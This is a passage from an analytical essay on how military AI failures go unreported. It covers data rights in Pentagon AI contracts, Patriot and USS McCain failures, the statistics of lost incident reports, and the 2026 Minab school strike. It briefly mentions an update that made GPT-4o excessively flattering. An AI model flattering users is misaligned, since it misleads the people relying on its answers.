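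The officials reported that later contracts had more specific requirements and tighter terms on data ownership and data rights, and that they were adding measures of model performance. Data rights remained difficult. Even after lawyers, programme staff and contracting officers spent two days discussing them, the officials still wanted more training.

This is the programme's own account, and GAO does not report whether the tighter terms gave Maven's engineers better access to failure data. Outsiders can hardly check this. Poulson's *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* reports that officials deleted the public records of roughly $200 million in AI surveillance contracts, including one for Maven worth $142 million. A defence official cited national-security exceptions in the purchasing rules to justify the deletion. Researchers at the Brennan Center's *Business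 of Military AI* project complain that even basic information about which AI systems the Pentagon is adopting, and how well they work, is hard to find.

Maven also shows why the contract terms have to cover a supplier's departure. Google built image-recognition software for the project, and more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter asking it to cancel the work. Managers declined, but the company later chose not to seek further Maven contracts. When a supplier leaves, the military loses access to what the supplier's engineers know about where the model fails, unless the contract requires them to write it down and hand it over. Google's contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it included that requirement.

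### Do contractors cut crews off from developers?

Good data rights achieve little if developers hear from users too late to act. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that DOD's usual way of buying software causes this delay. Under the "waterfall" model, officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and soldiers try it near the end, when changing the basic design would cost too much. Ding expects this to result in confusing controls, faults that nobody discovers because the developers do not know how crews work, and well-known faults that nobody fixes.

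His cases include the Patriot again, in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile that destroyed the battery's equipment but hurt nobody. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. These were three of the system's 12 engagements in the war.

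Patriot's technology for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones worked badly, and the problem had already appeared in training exercises. Testers had also found that the system could mistake an aircraft for a missile that homes in on radars, but nobody corrected this or included it in the crews' training. The Defense Science Board, another advisory panel, wrote in 2005 that it "remains puzzled" why no one had pushed through a proper fix. Ding attributes this to the development process. Raytheon, which had won the contract to modernise the software in 1985, left most user evaluation until the system was nearly complete. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot units for decades, said the developers believed that "when it's finished, it's finished".

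Northrop Grumman supplied the destroyer USS John McCain with a navigation system that had touch screens for steering and engine thrust. The programme had not consulted the Navy's specialists in how people use equipment. Sailors later told investigators that they regularly switched the touch screen off to avoid turning the rudder by accident, and ignored fault warnings because the display was hard to read. The Navy surveyed its crews only after the ship's 2017 collision, and they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

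The McCain case fits Ding's argument well, because the sailors knew about the problem and the designers had not asked them. The Patriot case fits less well, because crews, pilots and testers all knew that the system misidentified aircraft, and the Army would have learned very little from a better reporting channel. No one had to pay for a correction and prove that it worked, as with the transport-planning system that came up in exercise after exercise. An AI contract should therefore require the company to accept failure reports and to fix confirmed faults by a deadline.

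Official inquiries rarely put pressure on the company. Ding notes that military officers usually staff these inquiries and tend to avoid implicating the officials who bought the system. The Navy's 153-page report on the USS Vincennes refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, which developed the Aegis system.

Ding's theory rests on four American cases, and other causes were present in each. The McCain's crew was exhausted and poorly trained, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. In the one success, the number of flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul overloaded a planning tool, and the Air Force's own software team, Kessel Run, repaired it within 12 hours with the help of users' feedback. Unlike in the failures, the military managed the development itself and the developers worked in small steps, but it is unclear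 from this one case which mattered more.

Maven's teams planned weekly and delivered in 90-day cycles, which suggests that contractors can also work in small steps. But its early contracts gave officials no means to insist on quality. Frequent contact between users and developers can reveal faults sooner, but the company only has to act on them if the contract requires it.

### Commercial models on secret networks

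Frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, make the problem harder. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build them mainly for civilian customers, but armed forces now use them to search documents, summarise intelligence and plan. Steckler (2026) explains in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that Maven now includes them alongside its older image-recognition software.

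On the open internet, a company can learn from its customers' complaints and, where its terms allow, from their conversations. On a secret network those conversations have to stay inside, where most of the company's engineers cannot go. The military has the conversations but knows little about the model, including what it learned from and what changed in the latest version. Unless special terms apply, the parts of an incident record would divide up roughly like this:

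| Part of the record | The military | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Question and documents supplied | Has them, if it saves them | Sees them only through cleared staff or its own software on the network |
| Model version | Knows its name | Knows how it differs from the last one |
| Answer | Has it, if it saves it | Sees it only as it sees the question |
| User's action | Knows it, if someone records it | Rarely knows |
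| Outcome | Knows it, if someone checks | Rarely knows |

Neither the military nor the company can investigate an incident alone, because each holds only part of the data. Even with all the data, an investigation may not establish the cause. OpenAI had every log and could still only suggest why an update had made GPT-4o so flattering.

Rerunning a failure is also harder than with the lorry classifier. The army can keep an old classifier on a disk, but a company that hosts its own model may withdraw a version within a year or two. A language model's output is also partly random, so an engineer may have to ask the same question many times, with the same documents and settings, to see how often the error returns.

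The government can also lose access to a model for political reasons. After a dispute over contract limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March 2026 and banned the government from using its services. A federal judge overturned the decision in August. A lasting ban could leave investigators unable to rerun Anthropic's Claude model to examine past failures.

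DOD's chatbot platform for unclassified work, GenAI.mil, attracted more than 1.3 million users and tens of millions of prompts in its first five months, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). If one answer in a thousand were seriously wrong, the platform would have produced tens of thousands of such errors, far too many for the department to find by reading the answers.

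OpenAI has described its arrangement in the most detail, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It supplies its models to classified networks only through the cloud, runs its own safety software on them, and involves engineers and safety researchers who have security clearances. OpenAI should therefore see more than the table suggests.

The safety software is meant to check for violations of OpenAI's three red lines, which rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. A summary that confuses two villages violates none of them, so the software would probably not flag it. OpenAI's statement does not mention logs or incident records.

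A company that supplies AI to the military may know little about how it is used. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in a US strike on a school in Iran, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

### What the agreements of May 2026 say about logs

On 1 May 2026 DOD announced that eight companies would put their AI on its secret and top-secret networks "for lawful operational use". They were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. DefenseScoop's account of the announcement includes no terms on who keeps logs, how long they are kept, or who has to report a failure. Some terms may not have been settled yet, because a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the companies were still finalising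 the details.

The closest public evidence is a set of more than 400 heavily redacted pages that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. They concern DOD's July 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, along with later amendments. All four agreements provide for an exchange of information. DOD can give the companies test data and briefings on its missions, and the companies brief DOD on how their models perform. These exchanges could include discussion of failures, but the wording The Intercept quotes does not require either side to hand over records of them.

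OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026, which covers classified networks, has a section called "System Oversight" that the government blacked out entirely. The section may well deal with logs. The released Google and xAI documents have no such section, but the government has not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks.

Two of the papers may not reflect the final contract. They record a request for a model that would seldom refuse, which *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) made public. DOD and OpenAI replied that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision.

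The public therefore cannot tell whether the agreements require anyone to keep logs. This would matter less if a law settled the question. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government purchasing law, argues in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) that contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI, instead of laws and regulations. GAO can read classified contracts, but its detailed review covered only agreements awarded by February 2025, and the agreements discussed here all came later.

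### Both sides have secrets to protect

Companies have good reasons to guard their intellectual property. They spend large sums of their own money on AI, and a model's design and training are what they have to sell. If DOD could use everything a company produced, it could give that work to a competitor for the next contract. A large collection of questions put to a model and its answers could also help a competitor train another model to imitate it. Companies that don't need defence work may avoid it, and GAO lists concerns about intellectual property among the reasons DOD uses more flexible agreements.

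Buyers who give up too many data rights have problems later. Trope cites a 2006 GAO report, which found that the Army and Air Force had limited choices about how to maintain several weapons, including the F-22 fighter and the C-17 transport aircraft, because they lacked rights to the technical data. Price can be a problem too. The Army rejected one proposal for the XM-30's targeting AI that would have cost around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet.

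The military's case for secrecy is just as serious. Copying a file to a manufacturer's network gives spies a second place to steal it from, and the manufacturer may have foreign staff and foreign customers. If a company trained a shared model on military questions, other customers might be able to extract some of that material. The US General Services Administration (GSA) wrote contract terms for its own chatbot service that limit how far vendors can see users' conversations. GAO presents this as a useful example for other agencies. The limit protects privacy, but it also keeps vendors from seeing many of their models' mistakes.

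Most of this conflict is over the model, but an incident record does not need to include the model's inner workings. Officials on the more established projects told GAO that the government should prioritize owning data over buying algorithms. An army could own the whole record, limit its use to testing and investigation, and let the company keep its model. Company engineers with security clearances could study failures inside the military's network, so no files would have to leave it. The contract could also require the company to keep each version of the model available for some years after the army stops using it.

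This would cost money, and there may be too few engineers with clearances. The company would also still play a large part in judging its own product. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that relying on companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. An army that owns the records can at least give them to someone else to check.

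Models whose weights (the numbers that determine their behaviour) are open to download would remove some of the military's dependence on suppliers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that DOD had sought out open-source suppliers for its classified networks as well as companies with closed models. With an open model, the military can keep every version and rerun any failure without asking permission. But the developer would learn of a fault only if the military reported it, and every other copy might have the same fault.

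## How much longer does a failure stay hidden when reports are lost or scattered?

Some failures don't reach the people who could analyse them because drives are wiped, databases can't be searched, or contracts leave the logs with the supplier. Basic probability gives a rough estimate of the resulting delay. The inputs below are illustrative because nobody outside the armed forces, and perhaps nobody inside them, knows what share of military AI failures reaches an analyst.

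### The wait for a first report

Suppose a system fails in one particular way with probability p each time someone uses it, and a share q of those failures reaches an analyst. Each use has probability pq of producing a report that the analyst sees. If the uses are independent, the chance of n uses in a row without such a report is (1 − pq)ⁿ. When pq is small, it takes about 3/(pq) uses for this chance to fall to 5 percent, which gives the analyst a 95 percent chance of having seen at least one report. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is roughly −3.

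If the system fails once in 1,000 uses and every failure reaches the analyst, 3,000 uses are enough. Suppose instead that ground stations record half the failures, crews report 40 percent of the recorded ones, and units share a quarter of those reports with the analyst. Then only 5 percent of failures reach the analyst (q = 0.05), who needs 60,000 uses. A force that uses the system 100 times a day reaches that total in 600 days instead of 30, after about 60 failures instead of three.

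Because the shares multiply, improving the weakest step helps most.

| What the force improves | q | Uses needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 60,000 |
| Ground stations record every failure | 0.10 | 30,000 |
| Crews report every recorded failure | 0.125 | 24,000 |
| Units share every report | 0.20 | 15,000 |
| All three | 1 | 3,000 |

Based on these figures, a force that can make only one improvement should start with sharing. A duty to report, like the one a House subcommittee proposed in May 2026, would mainly raise the second share. With that duty alone, the analyst would still have to wait for 24,000 uses.

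Lost reports matter much less when a fault is common. The classifier in the scrubland mislabels 12 vehicles in 100, so even with q at 0.05 an analyst would probably hear of an error within 500 labels, which the brigade's drones produce in a few hours. Failures stay hidden longest when the fault is rare or crews seldom use the weapon.

The same arithmetic, which statisticians call the rule of three, limits what an absence of reports can prove. If nothing goes wrong in n uses, one can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. For 3,000 uses that means below 1 in 1,000, provided that every failure would have come to light. If only 5 percent would have, the limit is 1 in 50. An officer who reads "no reported problems in 3,000 uses" therefore can't conclude much without knowing q, the share of failures that come to light. US Patriot batteries had roughly 47 engagements in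 the 1991 war. Even if every one had succeeded and been fully recorded, the 95 percent limit on the true failure rate would have been about 6 percent.

### Four services and one fault

One report can be a fluke, so an analyst may wait for three before raising an alarm. Suppose four services each use the same system 1,500 times, the fault again occurs once in 1,000 uses, and each service records and reports all its own failures. Each service will have 1.5 failures on average.

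Counts of rare events like these roughly follow the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of each possible count when the average is known. With an average of 1.5 failures, a service working alone has an 81 percent chance of seeing two or fewer and so missing the fault. An analyst who sees all 6,000 uses expects six failures, and the chance of seeing two or fewer drops to 6 percent. The last column below shows how often the alarm would go off if the system had only a harmless error rate of 1 in 10,000.

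| Who looks at the reports | Alarm when the fault is real | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One service alone | 19% | 0.05% |
| At least one of four separate services | 57% | 0.2% |
| One analyst with all the reports | 94% | 2.3% |

The 57 percent figure slightly overstates how well the separate services do, because an alarm in one service does not warn the other three unless someone passes it on.

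Pooling reports produces some extra false alarms, but it still works better than having separate services raise the alarm sooner. If each service raises the alarm at two reports, the chance that at least one catches the fault rises to 90 percent, but the chance of a false alarm somewhere rises to 4 percent. A pooled analyst who waits for three reports does better on both measures because each decision uses more evidence.

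Pooling cannot make up for lost records, though. If the four services share all their records but half the failures never get into them, the chance of an alarm falls to 58 percent. That is about the same chance as if they recorded every failure but shared no records.

All of this depends on knowing the harmless error rate. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) list baselines and alarm thresholds among the gaps in civilian practice. People at their workshops were still asking whether anyone had established a baseline.

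### How much gets lost in practice?

The military evidence on q is thin. *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022), from the research organisation RAND, looks at how US commands handle reports of civilian casualties. It describes commands that each kept strike data on their own spreadsheets. In one case, the damage assessment sat on a classified network that the reviewing officials could not open. In another, somebody had replaced the tool that stored the video, and an official had to fly to another country to watch it. One US officer told RAND that "data is missing, but I can't tell you how much".

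Medicine has better figures, because researchers can examine patients closely and then check how many of the harms they find were also reported to the official system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94 percent of the reactions that researchers detected had never been reported. That makes q 0.06, close to the invented 0.05, and with a fault rate of 1 in 1,000 the wait is 50,000 uses. In the middle half of the studies, 82 to 98 percent of reactions went unreported, which would make the wait about 17,000 to 150,000 uses.

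These figures can't be applied directly to drones. A doctor often cannot tell whether a drug or the illness caused a symptom, whereas an operator who sees a farmer on a "rocket launcher" knows at once that the label is wrong. Doctors may also skip well-known reactions, so underreporting of new and surprising ones could be smaller. The number is also old, and *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, a much more recent study, still describes the extent of underreporting as unknown and possibly different from drug to drug.

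Hospitals offer a closer parallel, because auditors there followed known events from one step to the next. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) started with harm that its auditors had found among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the hospitals' own systems had missed 49 percent of 266 events, and the auditors could not tell for another 16 percent. The hospitals had captured the remaining 94. The auditors had enough information on 48 of these, and the hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48 and made changes after 11. If the 48 are typical and the unclear cases count as missed, about one harm event in eight led to an investigation and one in twelve to a change.

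According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, the rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to outside authorities. They reported five of those, plus seven others voluntarily. So 12 of the 266 events, fewer than 5 percent, are known to have reached anyone who could compare hospitals.

For 46 percent of the missed events, hospital staff did not think what had happened counted as harm. When hospitals decided against investigating, it was often because the event was a known complication and therefore expected. A drone operator may similarly dismiss a wrong label as one of the software's usual quirks.

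Hospitals seem to have improved. An earlier audit, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, found that incident reporting captured an estimated 14 percent of events. Part of the gain may come from counting differently, since the later audit also included other surveillance, such as medical record reviews.

An army could measure its own q in the same way. It would pick flights at random, have specialists check every label, and count how many of the errors they found had already reached the analyst. A small audit would give only a rough estimate. If the specialists found 40 errors and the analyst had heard of two, the best estimate would be 5 percent, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 17 percent. Even so, the army would have a much better estimate than the officer who spoke to RAND could give.

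### Reports without a count, and versions that keep changing

The alarm at three reports was set for 6,000 uses. Suppose the services used the system 60,000 times and nobody kept count. A harmless rate of 1 in 10,000 would then produce six reports on average, and the alarm would sound 94% of the time even with nothing wrong. The analyst couldn't distinguish this from a real fault, because the extra reports could come from either a worse system or heavier use.

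An increase in reports can also simply mean that more people are reporting. The German study notes that reports to EudraVigilance, the European Union's database of drug reactions, have grown, and that most of the growth seems to come from non-serious reports by patients and other non-professionals after a 2012 change in the law. An army that introduces an easier reporting form should expect reported AI errors to jump in the same month. It would be a mistake to withdraw the model because of that jump, or to blame the form and scrap it.

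Software updates also make faults harder to detect, because only uses of the new version can reveal a fault that the update introduced. With monthly updates and 100 uses a day, each version gets about 3,000 uses. With complete reporting, the analyst has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one instance of a fault that affects 1 in 1,000 uses before the next version arrives. If q is 0.05, the chance is 14 percent. The Army changed Patriot's software six times during the 1991 war, and commercial suppliers now release new models so often that people at the NIST workshops named keeping up with them as a problem.

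If a fault survives an update, reports about the old version are still evidence about the new one, so the count need not restart. An engineer can check whether it survived by running the saved inputs through both versions. Until she does, two complaints about June's version and two about July's might be four reports of one fault, or reports of two faults, one of which the supplier has already fixed.

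### Failures that nobody checks

The calculation so far assumes that the operator has some chance of noticing every failure, but many failures have little or no chance of being noticed. An operator takes a second look when the classifier labels a farm lorry as a launcher, but when it labels a launcher as a farm lorry, the drone flies on and nobody checks. For misses of this kind q can be close to zero, and the wait of 3/(pq) uses would then last longer than any war.

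Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017). In the paper's example of bail, a court learns whether a defendant would return for the hearing only if the judge releases him, so the known outcomes are an unrepresentative sample selected by past decisions.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives the example of a lending company that D'Amour once advised. When the AI was stricter than the human loan officers, the company could check its decisions, because the officers had made the loans and the repayment records showed who was right. When the AI was more lenient, the officers had made no loan, so there was no repayment record. Similarly, there is no record to show whether the classifier was right about the vehicles it labels harmless.

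If a classifier labels 300 of 10,000 vehicles as launchers and crews look at all 300, they can say exactly how many were wrong. Nobody looks at the other 9,700, so the number of missed launchers could be anything from none to 9,700. If a patrol or a better sensor checks 300 of those at random and finds no launcher, the rule of three gives a ceiling of 1 percent, or 97 missed launchers. Lowering the ceiling to about ten takes 3,000 checks that find no launcher, and in hostile country people would die on some of those patrols.

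Statistics can only partly make up for the missing data. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections for a skewed sample often fail here, even if the data include everything the decision-maker knew. They suggest using cases in which experts consistently agree. For instance, an army could treat a vehicle as harmless if experienced analysts nearly always judge its kind to be harmless. This works as long as the analysts are right, but a good decoy is designed to fool all of them.

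*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates under two conditions. Among cases with the same recorded information, the choice of which to check must be unrelated to the truth, and every kind of case must have some chance of being checked. Neither condition holds in battle, because crews look more closely at vehicles that seem odd to them for reasons nobody logs, and they never look more closely at vehicles with a harmless label.

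Without such conditions, one can often get a range. D'Amour describes a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for randomised trials in which some people decide with AI help and others without it. The trial can show exactly which group decides better, even though many outcomes stay hidden. For an AI acting alone, it gives only upper and lower limits. The gap between those limits depends mainly on how often the AI would have chosen the action that reveals the truth when the humans did not. An army could run the same trial with inspections, where some crews use the classifier to choose which vehicles to inspect and others choose without it. The army would learn whether the classifier helps its crews, but not how many launchers went undetected.

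Mistaken strikes can stay hidden because a missile often destroys the evidence of what it hit. The Intercept (2020) reported on an unpublished Defense Department study of strikes in Afghanistan, which found that the first damage assessments from the air had missed civilian casualties in 90 percent of the cases it analysed. That figure is not an error rate for all strikes. A separate study covered in the same article found that US investigators had interviewed civilian witnesses only 21.5 percent of the time. After a strike in Mosul in March 2017, the bodies on the lower floors were found only through a visit to the site.

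Some errors come to light only because someone outside the military complains. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, describes a November 2015 strike in Ramadi, Iraq, that killed a child whom the targeting team had taken for "an unknown heavy object". A later review on a 62-inch high-definition screen showed a smaller person moving beside an adult. The military carried out such reviews in response to allegations of civilian harm, so a similar mistake that led to no allegation would have stayed in the files as a correct identification. The New York Times found in the military's documents that officials had dismissed many of the allegations they did receive with hardly any evaluation.

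These were human errors, mostly from before AI played much part in targeting, but they matter because an AI system inherits the same records. As of 2018, the US military's formal method for estimating collateral damage had never been calibrated against the results of real operations, according to a study quoted by Defense Daily. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote the study, had also worked on the Joint Staff's own study of civilian casualties. He and his co-authors thought the method might overestimate harm in some situations and underestimate it in others, which nobody could know without comparing its estimates to outcomes.

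### What civilian practitioners still find hard

Organizations outside the military have this difficulty too. For their NIST report, Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in the spring of 2025 with more than 200 people from industry, universities and government, including DOD. Participants said they lacked high-quality ground truth, among other things. According to one of the papers, after a system is deployed the correct answers often arrive late, cost a lot or never come.

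Several of the other complaints map directly to q. Logs are scattered across many machines and hard to put back together. Companies have little incentive to report incidents, and much of the relevant information is proprietary. Participants were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. One said that users either ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. An operator who unknowingly accepted a wrong label has no reason to be unhappy, so a survey won't uncover the error.

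Other problems would remain even if q were 1. It can be unclear what to do after monitoring detects an anomaly, and there is no agreement on how often to re-evaluate a system or what should trigger a re-evaluation. The report's list of barriers also includes the unanswered question of how to monitor a system on a network cut off from the outside, where much military AI runs.

Rao and colleagues drew these problems from unattributed notes of what practitioners said. They did not measure how common each problem is, and they focused mainly on generative AI. Some of the problems are easier to handle with a lorry classifier, because a lorry either is or is not a launcher, whereas experts may disagree about whether a summary of an intelligence report is good.

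### Where the arithmetic misleads

One grave event can expose a fault that dozens of small ones have not. Suppose that one failure in 100 is a disaster that nobody can overlook, and that each of the other 99 has a 5 percent chance of reaching the analyst (q = 0.05). The first failure to come to light is then about the 17th on average, instead of the 20th as the formula gives. But the chance that a disaster is the first sign of the fault is about 1 in 6, compared with 1 in 100 when every failure is reported.

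Even that assumes that disasters get noticed. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, an often fatal drug reaction in which the skin detaches. Of 674 cases over six years, 4 percent reached the national monitoring programme. The hospital auditors also found that severe harm was no more likely to be captured than temporary harm.

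Failures also cluster, which the formula does not account for. It assumes that each failure has its own 5 percent chance of getting through, so 100 failures would all stay hidden less than one time in 100. But perhaps q is 5 percent because one brigade in 20 reports everything and the other 19 report nothing. If the fault appears only on one brigade's terrain, there is a 95 percent chance that this brigade does not report, and the fault will then stay hidden however often the system fails there. An average q can completely hide this difference between brigades, so the audit of random flights should give a figure for each unit. Clustering can also help if the brigade does report, because a dozen wrong labels in one valley in one week are much easier to recognise as a pattern than a dozen spread over a year and three continents.

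Pooling reports can also carry their errors into the shared database. For example, one incident could be entered twice, once by the operator and once by the intelligence unit that reviewed the video. If this happened every time, two real events would be enough to trigger an alarm set at three reports, and the false-alarm rate in the four-service example would rise from 2.3 to 12 percent. A common incident number prevents this double counting.

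Wrong ground truth is harder to catch. If one service logs burnt-out farm lorries as launchers destroyed, and the others retrain their classifiers on its records, all of their classifiers will learn to label such lorries as launchers. Their outputs will then match each other and the database, so neither comparison will reveal the error. Before anyone trains on a shared label, the service that supplied it should record whether it was established by a patrol on the ground, a second sensor or only the classifier's own output.

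## What did the strike on the school in Minab show?

A wrong entry in a shared database seems to have led the US military to bomb a primary school. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. US records still listed the site as a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. DOD has investigated the strike but has not published its findings, so most public information comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

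The children were in morning lessons. According to the legal website Just Security, missiles struck the compound three times. After the first impact, the principal reportedly moved pupils into an interior prayer room, and the second impact hit that room. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission put the death toll at 157 and cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Bloomberg investigated the strike in September 2026 and put the number of children killed at 123 or more. Airwars spent months compiling the victims' names and ages from open sources and published them, according to its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026).

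### What officials have said in public

President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible for the strike. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told 60 Minutes DOD was still investigating and that the United States never targets civilians, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command, who commanded the war, dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said the US had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on civilian sites, according to The Intercept (2026).

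Cooper also testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, but the military has not officially accepted responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. In July Trump said old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have played a part. He also suggested, without evidence, that pictures of American missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated, and said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

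Officials have publicly connected the strike only loosely with a US attack and have said almost nothing about its cause. But they knew more than they disclosed. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit.

Members of Congress have described the causes in more detail, but mostly by quoting the press. A July letter on Senator Schiff's website (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) attributes its account of the investigation to "recent press reporting", so it is evidence of what senators were asking but not a second source for the facts.

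### How the school stayed in the target file

The press accounts agree on the main points. Bloomberg spoke to officials involved in the unreleased review, and *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises what they said. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) gives a longer summary and comes from a newsletter that campaigns against the administration. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* draws on a Los Angeles Times investigation. CNN's sources added later details.

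| What existed | Who held it | Why it did not correct the target file |
|---|---|---|
| A 2019 note that the naval building seemed to have become a school | An intelligence analyst, in a digital tool | The tool had no link to the main target database |
| Several later reviews of the site | Intelligence staff | Nobody updated the database |
| Satellite images about seven years old | Staff who prepared the target | It is not known whether anyone compared them with newer ones |
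| Warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was out of date | Users of the software for preparing targets | Senior commanders bypassed them |
| One remaining civilian-harm specialist, where there had been ten | Central Command | No such specialist reviewed the site |

The site had changed long before the war. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. According to Erfan, a 2018 image showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

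These dates make it hard to blame the strike on old images alone. Images that were seven years old in February 2026 would date from about 2019, after the playground markings had appeared. If both reports are right, anyone looking for a school could probably have recognized one in the old images. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argues that reviewers who already believed the site was military would have had little reason to doubt it unless they compared new images with older ones.

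The 2019 note is the closest thing in this case to an incident report, because someone saw the error and wrote it down. The main target database, MIDB, is run by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the military's intelligence service. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. A more automated replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 GAO criticised long-standing deficiencies in the system. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, and that some target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

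Unlike the cable about Hazmi's flight, the note was important on its own, because a school does not belong on a target list. But linking the two systems might not have been enough. Analysts looked at the site several more times and the entry did not change, which suggests that nobody was responsible for deciding whether the note was right and updating the record. Jack Shanahan, a former head of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely fill the posts.

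Gizmodo, citing the New York Times, reported that the DIA passed the site to Central Command as a target. Central Command then used outdated information to create the coordinates, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

Three sources told CNN that the software for preparing targets contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises their account). The sources said that this directly contributed to the strike. It is less clear what the commanders knew. A warning that a file is old does not show that the building is a school, and if hundreds of Iranian files carried the same warning, it would not have made Minab stand out.

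US doctrine also includes an optional step, called target vetting, in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is still unclear whether that review included vetting.

### Was the AI system at fault?

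Central Command planned the strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, suggests possible targets, and lets staff plan strikes in the same program. Its language models, including Anthropic's Claude, summarise documents. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Maven cut the time needed to work on target lists from hours to minutes.

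In March, the people who spoke to reporters mostly did not blame the software. Anonymous officials told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause. Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, said the base was a fixed site of the kind the US picks in advance, probably from a list compiled over decades. They said the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. They thought a machine might well have caught the mistake, since an internet search would have turned up the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. A July letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) also refers to preselected lists of "verified" targets.

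The September accounts are less favourable to the software. Officials involved in the review told Bloomberg that heavy reliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with outdated intelligence and short deadlines. Some Central Command staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven recommended the site as a target.

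Palantir replied that it is "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. He may well be right, but the software could still be partly at fault if that person was relying on it to catch errors.

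These accounts are more compatible than their headlines suggest. Maven may have recommended a building that was already on the list, with a label that people had given it years earlier. In that case, the software did not create the error but helped it pass through a process that had very little time left to catch it. Erfan's headline, in which the Pentagon "blames AI", is stronger than the findings in the article, where AI is one of several causes. Albergotti's headline, which blames humans and not AI, came six months before Bloomberg reported the review's findings.

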